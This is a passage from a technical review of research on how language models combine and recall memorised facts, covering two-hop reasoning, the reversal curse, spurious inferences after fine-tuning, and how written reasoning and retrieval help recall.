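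Balesni and colleagues had tried the two penalties in the table. These act on the same phrase as Shi's term, but they push the internal state towards the bridge's output or input embedding, which represents the word as the model writes it or as it enters the network. Shi's term instead uses the state that the model forms after processing the word. Changing only this target to either embedding lowered accuracy to between 0.22 and 0.27 on all three models.

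The model combined newly taught facts more often than its original ones (0.71 against 0.54), apparently because the original facts had not been taught with this method. When Shi used the method to rewrite facts that Qwen2.5-7B could already recall, accuracy on chains where it could recall both facts rose from 0.75 to 0.89. Pretraining evidently leaves many facts in a form that is less than ideal for further reasoning.

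The marking was generous. An answer counted if it contained the right name, and the model had two chances, once with a question and once with an unfinished sentence. Under stricter marking, which rejected answers that also named the bridge entity or the old answer, scores for Qwen2.5-7B fell to 0.50 with the new loss and 0.35 for the model's original facts, so the order stayed the same.

The method also did less damage to other knowledge. After training with the new loss, Qwen2.5-7B still gave 66% of the facts it had known about other subjects of the same relation, compared with 42% after ordinary fine-tuning. Losing 34% of them is still a lot of damage for changing a single fact.

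The most important limit is that the model had already learned about the bridge entities in pretraining. It had learned who leads Japan, and it had a representation of Japan to copy. The same is true of Shi's test on the invented people of Balesni and colleagues, where Llama's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.49, compared with 0.67 when the question named the real bridge entity. If the bridge is Cody Ross, the model has no representation of her from pretraining, and the fact about her school is also new. Shi's diagnosis therefore explains why a new first fact so often fails to connect with an old second one, but it does not explain the total failure with two invented facts.

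One of Shi's comparisons suggests that a fact in the second position needs a separate remedy. AlphaEdit, a method that writes a fact directly into early feedforward blocks, scored 0.46 to 0.53 on the 213 questions. It scored only 0.02 to 0.12 when the subject of the changed fact was an unnamed bridge, so that the model needed the fact for a later step. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that an early site supports the first step and a late site supports the second.

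### False implications

A model that draws conclusions from new facts may also draw false ones. Earlier work by Gekhman, Kaplan and their colleagues showed that learning new facts can corrupt old answers. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a different error, in which the model infers something about the new subject that doesn't follow.

They gave invented people one of five facts, such as the city they live in, and paired each fact with an implication, such as the language they speak. The training data included every person's fact, but the implication for only 20% of the people. They then tested whether the model would infer the implication for the rest, for example that Raul speaks French because he lives in Paris. Other datasets used arbitrary pairings, such as cities with the wrong languages or countries with programming languages, so the model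 might infer from Raul's country that he codes in Java.

The score is again the average rank of the expected answer, with 0 the best. There were ten candidates, five facts and five implications.

| Model | City, real language | City, wrong language | Country, programming language | Profession, colour | Sport, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
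| Qwen2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

All five models drew the valid conclusion almost every time, helped by facts about cities and languages from pretraining. The evidence for the arbitrary pairs is more mixed. A model that had learned only that the answer should be a language would rank the five languages at random and average 2.0. Several scores are close to that, and Qwen2's 4.55 is no better than ranking all ten candidates at random. But half of the 20 scores for arbitrary pairs are below 1, which is hard to explain unless the models had learned the pairing, and as few as four examples of each pair were enough for this.

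Huang and colleagues attribute both kinds of conclusion to the same preference for a small nuclear norm that explains the identity bridge. In a simplified example, the training data states that Ann lives in Paris, Ann speaks French and Raul lives in Paris. The table shows how strongly each name supports each answer. Training fixes three entries at 1 and leaves the fourth, x, free.

| | Paris | French |
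|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

If training kept the sum of the squared entries as small as possible, x would be 0 and the model would infer nothing about Raul's language. The nuclear norm of this table is

√(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|)

which is √5 (about 2.24) when x is 0 but only 2 when x is 1. Minimising it therefore makes Raul speak French. Nothing in the calculation depends on what the second column means, so the result would be the same for Java.

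Huang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a one-layer transformer that keeps its value and output weight matrices separate, as real transformers do. When they merged the two matrices into one, the model memorised the same facts but produced no conclusions, valid or false.

Calling the arbitrary cases "hallucination" is slightly harsh. If everyone in the data who lives in Paris and has a known programming language uses Java, guessing that Raul, who also lives in Paris, uses Java is reasonable induction. The model goes wrong because it treats a handful of examples as a rule and cannot distinguish a meaningful connection from a coincidence. Teaching a model new facts so that it can reason with them is likely to produce some inferences of this sort as well.

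### Facts learned in pretraining

Models give correct answers more easily when both facts come from pretraining, but those answers are harder to interpret. Balesni and colleagues asked models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Qwen families two-hop queries about real people and things, counting only queries where the model could recall both facts separately. Many of the models scored zero on most types of question when they had to answer directly. The accuracy gap between answering directly and answering with written reasoning may shrink as models grow, but some of the correct answers could have been memorised as single facts rather than worked out by combining two.

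A stricter test leaves out every query whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training text, or that a model could guess. The best models of 2024 combined facts they knew in about 80% of the remaining cases when the bridge entity was a country, but in only about 5% when it was a year. These models were therefore capable of latent reasoning, but only with certain kinds of fact. Writers on the web probably refer to a country indirectly ("her home country") and then say something about it far more often than they do with a year, which would give models practice at both lookups.

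*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) also examines which known facts a model can use. It separates active facts, which support new inferences, from inert ones, which the model can only recall. The inferences are statistical, such as whether a model that has learned to associate Paris with a crab will also associate Munich with one. The best predictor of generalisation was whether a linear formula could read the fact from the model's internal state before fine-tuning. This was a better predictor than recall, even after allowing for how often the subject occurred in text. Perfect recall of a fact from pretraining is therefore also a poor guide to whether the model can use it.

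### Newer models

Scores have risen a lot since 2024. A test from January 2026 uses numbers to link real facts that are unlikely to occur together. In one question, models had to name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. They had to answer immediately, and always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%.

| Model | Two-hop | Three-hop |
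|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failures. Claude Opus 4.5, which did worse than Opus 4 on this test, knew 99.7% of the single facts and got 96.8% of the questions right when it could reason in writing.

The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. Without them, Gemini scored 46% on two-hop and 18% on three-hop questions, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. The numbers are irrelevant to the question, but they give the model more positions at which to compute, though each position still passes through the same number of layers. Gemini's reasoning cannot be turned off. The test counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

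The same models were better at adding up several recalled numbers than at chaining the same number of facts. This matches the small transformers' success at comparing two facts.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, did at least as well as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on each of 24 hand-written questions, and often did far better. Each question was asked at least 20 times. Four of the questions are versions of one chain, which goes from a city to its airport, then to the inventor the airport is named after, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the element with that atomic number. The longer versions add steps at the beginning.

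| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same capital, with the river described as the longest through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Two dozen questions are too few for a general score, and Astra may have skipped some steps, since names such as Einstein, Ulm and the Danube often occur together. Still, accuracy fell as the chain got longer, as one would expect if the model was working through it.

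Astra's design may be part of the reason. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, as looped transformers do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the longest sequence of computations in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, extra depth alone seems unlikely to account for the improvement. Looping could still help the model look up stored facts a second time, as it did in the small transformers. OpenAI instead credits the model's greater general ability. Separating the two explanations would require comparing Astra with a model trained in the same way but without loops, ideally on invented facts that each model had learned separately.

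## Recalling memorised facts into text before reasoning

A model that cannot combine two memorised facts internally can often combine them in writing. Asked which school Gene Finley's mother attended, it can proceed as follows:

1. It writes "Gene Finley's mother is". Training on that fact has made "Cody Ross" the likely continuation.
2. Her name is now part of the text, so the model can write "Cody Ross went to" and continue with "Redwood University".
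3. Both facts are now in context, and the model copies the school into its answer.

Both lookups run in the trained direction, and neither needs a copy of a fact in the upper layers. This is presumably why Balesni and colleagues' models did well on new facts once they could write out their reasoning. But errors add up, so a model that recalls each fact independently 90% of the time gets both right only 81% of the time.

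A model may need to write out a fact before reasoning about it, even when the question involves only that fact. In a follow-up to their biography experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li used models that recalled everyone's birth month perfectly. They fine-tuned these models on 25,000 examples of whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. The models still failed on other people unless they wrote the month first, and practice at writing the month did not improve their answers when they skipped that step. Some models could give a full birth date but struggled to give only the year, which came last in the date.

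By contrast, GPT-4 could tell whether two small numbers in its prompt added up to an even number without writing out the sum. The trouble seems to come from operating on facts that are stored in the weights but not yet written in the text.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen and colleagues compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset with putting the same dataset in its prompt, using the same multiple-choice questions for both. One dataset described the invented celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*. Two others used nonsense words, one for comparisons and one for syllogisms such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The largest had 2,200 short articles about 110 categories modelled on real animals and objects but given nonsense names.

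The last column of the table shows a remedy, which adds generated implications of the facts to the fine-tuning data.

| Query | Facts in the prompt, compared with plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with generated implications |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity reversals | Almost perfect, against almost zero | About as good as the prompt |
| Nonsense reversals | Noticeably better | Better than the prompt |
| Nonsense syllogisms | Much better | Better than the prompt |
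| Articles, new wording | Somewhat better | Better than plain fine-tuning |
| Articles, reversals and syllogisms | Clearly better | Often better than the prompt |
| Articles, categories with only one stated fact | Hardly better | Still poor |

The near-zero score on celebrity reversals exaggerates the problem. Guessing among four options would score 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse because it always favoured names it had been trained to write as answers, and the correct names had only appeared at the start of their sentences.

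Plain fine-tuning did better than chance on the articles, even on reversals. Other facts in the articles can suggest the same answer. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings may link them with birds even if it never saw "eagles are a type of bird".

On some queries, including syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the dataset in its prompt than after fine-tuning on it. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also made the larger model much worse at reversing facts in its prompt.

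### Adding implications to the training data

Lampinen and colleagues generated the implications by prompting a language model in two ways. In one prompt, they asked it to rephrase and reverse a single sentence, so that "trillips are taller than zax" also yields "zax are shorter than trillips". In the other, they gave it the whole training set and asked for everything that followed from one document combined with the rest. They then fine-tuned Gemini on the original text and the new statements together.

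This works because the model can draw conclusions from text in its prompt that it cannot draw from its weights. The model draws these conclusions once, before training, then memorises them. Splitting the enlarged documents into single sentences helped further. When a document states a fact twice, the model can predict the second statement from the first, so it probably learns less from the second.

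Developers also rewrite text on a much larger scale, before pretraining. Nemotron-CC, a web corpus from Nvidia, combines quality filtering with rewriting by language models. Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* cites Nvidia's comparison of 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens. The model trained on Nemotron-CC scored 3 points higher on a benchmark average than one trained on DCLM, and 7 points higher than one trained on FineWeb-Edu. DCLM and FineWeb-Edu are heavily filtered but not rewritten. Their filtering also differs from Nemotron-CC's, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from rewriting.

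### Training a model to recall in writing

Generated implications have to cover each fact and each kind of question in advance. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tried teaching the model a procedure instead. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on nonsense facts like those in the articles, showed it a few examples of useful reasoning, and then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The model learned to write a long passage, often called thinking, in which it recalled relevant facts before answering.

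The researchers taught the model two separate sets of facts but trained it to reason about only the first. On syllogisms, thinking worked about as well as having all the facts in the prompt, and it worked similarly well on the second set. Generated implications for the first set gave no measurable benefit on the second. The comparison was fairly strict because the models without thinking were also trained with reinforcement learning.

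Reversals were harder. Thinking helped a lot when the model could reach the answer through a chain of other facts, but without such a chain the model did much worse than one with the facts in its prompt.

The question "Who is Cody Ross's child?" shows why. The model has learned to get from Gene Finley to Cody Ross, so writing "Cody Ross" gives it nothing to look up. It has to guess:

1. It writes the name of someone it remembers, such as Tom Reed.
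2. It recalls who Tom Reed's mother is. She is not Cody Ross, so it rejects him.
3. It tries other names until it reaches Gene Finley, recalls that his mother is Cody Ross, and answers.

Every lookup here is a forward one. But the right name has to come up, and the model has to recognise it when it does. If the model tries k different people out of n equally likely ones, and recognises a true match with probability v, then

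chance of success ≈ v × k / n

ignoring false matches. With 100 children, 20 guesses and v = 0.9, the chance is 18%.

Chaudhry and colleagues saw this strategy in a test with 120 invented celebrities. They also trained the model to write random names from the list, to make sure it could produce the names. In one successful attempt, the question described a free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. The model recalled and rejected at least 17 other people, two of them twice.

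Plain fine-tuning failed this test even with 16 attempts per question. With thinking, the model got some answers right, and more with repeated attempts, but its accuracy on a single attempt was low and its checks were unreliable. Allen-Zhu and Li had found accuracy of almost 0% on such questions, whatever the prompt. Their dataset had 100,000 people, so going through candidates would have been close to hopeless.

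### What thinking recovers

Thinking works much better on real facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the preceding text from the passage, and as recalled if the model answered most questions about it correctly. A direct question asks for the item that came second in the passage, and a reverse question asks for the one that came first.

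GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts in every wording and direction tested. With thinking, they failed on 11% to 12%. Among stored facts, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones without thinking. Thinking added about 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Thinking also helped more with rare facts than with popular ones. In Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

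Models built for thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. For facts they had not stored, the figure was at most 20%. This suggests that thinking mostly helps a model find what it has stored, although a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to work it out.

It is less obvious why thinking helps with a question that needs only one fact. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues found two reasons in *Thinking to Recall* (2026). The first is extra computation, which they tested by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length.

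| Before answering | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Meaningless text produced most of the improvement in single-answer accuracy. Repeating the sentence only once helped less, so the benefit did not come merely from turning on the thinking mode. Very long filler made the results worse again.

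The second reason thinking helps is that related facts help the model recall the answer. This effect mattered more when the researchers allowed many attempts and counted any correct answer as a success. They extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking turned off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking. For example, the model first named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal, but answered correctly after a list of the first nine.

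The recalled facts can be false. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4% of cases when all the recalled facts were true and in 26.4% when at least one was false. Much of this difference arises because harder questions produce more errors in both the recalled facts and the final answers. A smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

By default, models may also recall facts less well than they could. Ma and Hewitt (2026) report in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that telling reasoning models to think step by step improves their recall, and that reinforcement learning can improve it too.

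### Recognising an answer and recalling it

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* also tested the models on multiple-choice versions of its questions. In this format, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. The paper concludes that models store the association in both directions, and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Suppose the question is "Who is Cody Ross's child?" and Gene Finley is one of four options. A model can recall each option's mother and pick the one whose mother is Cody Ross, as a thinking model does with its own guesses, using only the forward link from child to mother. The paper's test of storage has the same weakness, because the model has to continue a passage from its beginning. A model that stored the two directions separately, and had learned only the forward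 one, could pass both tests.

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* provides a better test because it controlled the order of the training text. The researchers fine-tuned chat models on text about invented celebrities that always put either the name or the description first. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. Free answers are scored by how many of the correct answer's words they contain. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions, which have four options, would score 25%.

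| Order in training | Question gives | Free answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | Name | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name, then description | Description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description, then name | Name | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Description, then name | Description | 86.1% | 31.4% |

The second row resembles the result for Wikipedia facts, since the model could not produce the name but could usually pick it out. Surprisingly, in the fourth row the model could produce the name from the description, yet it did little better than chance when the name was one of four options. If it had stored an association that worked in both directions, or had only learned which words occur together, it should have passed the multiple-choice test too.

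The researchers then asked several models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. Most of the facts the models wrote began with a name, regardless of the order used in training. This works only if the name also came first in training. After training with the name last, Llama 2 13B credited a symphony by Uriah Hawthorne to Xavier Pendleton, another of the options.

Reversal is therefore a recall problem in a limited sense. The weights contain enough to confirm the right name once it appears in the text, but they may not contain a link leading to it. GPT-5's 74% on reverse questions doesn't settle this, because web text may state many of these facts in both orders. Real questions also contain clues, such as a place or a profession, that narrow the candidates. This is probably why thinking nearly closed the gap for Wikipedia facts but not for invented celebrities.

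### Retrieving the original text

A model can also bring a stored fact into context by retrieving the training text that contained it. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that this complements what the model has stored in its weights. The term "latent learning" comes from experiments in which rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. When they were hungry later, they went straight to the food they had passed. Similarly, "Plato taught Aristotle" contains the answer to "Who taught Aristotle?", but learning to predict the sentence from left to right gives a model no practice at answering that question. Lampinen and colleagues argue that training mainly stores what helps with the current task, but that a model with the original sentence in context can use it for other tasks.

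One experiment used 4,096 codebooks, each a table for translating one set of symbols into another. The training data included every table in full and many encoded messages, but some entries never appeared in the messages for their codebook. A small transformer trained on this data could recite the tables, and could use any entry if the table was in its prompt. Without the table in its prompt, it almost always failed to encode messages made of entries that the training messages had left out.

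A second experiment used 20,000 facts about 1,000 entities and trained the model on the reversed form of all but 200. The model scored close to zero on those 200, which is worse than Wang and Sun's result with single-symbol names. The reason for the difference is unclear.

The researchers then put a relevant training document in the prompt, mixed with irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. The model did very well on both tests, whereas irrelevant documents alone did not help much. The model also needed training in how to use its prompt. When the training data had no documents containing both a fact and its reversal, accuracy on the 200 reversals was only about 12%, even with the right document in the prompt.

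In these experiments, the researchers chose the relevant document themselves. A real system would have to find it, perhaps knowing only Cody Ross's name. Generated implications avoid this search, but someone has to anticipate the questions before training. The researchers therefore expect the two methods to work best together.

### Two hops within a prompt

A model may fail to combine two facts immediately even when both are in the prompt. In *Part 4.2*, Allen-Zhu pretrained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens each. In one test, a prompt of about 100 tokens listed the birth years of three people and stated that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. The models had to give the birth year of one of the second three.

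Almost every model scored within 5 points of 33.3%, the score expected from guessing among the three years. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of the advantage when the statements were spread through 500 tokens of unrelated text. But all the models that took a simpler test, which stated the person's birth year outright, scored at least 99% when there was no unrelated text. Since these models could do a single lookup, writing out the intermediate name should in principle turn the harder question into two single lookups.

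The limit applies to base models, which have had no training after pretraining. Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on far more text, did better than chance in the similar test by Balesni and colleagues, and the newest frontier models can chain several facts without writing out the steps. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple two-hop examples in pretraining data from an early stage, which the 64 runs did not test. In earlier work, however, a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters and extra connections between neighbouring tokens quickly learned an artificial multi-step lookup task when its training data included examples throughout.
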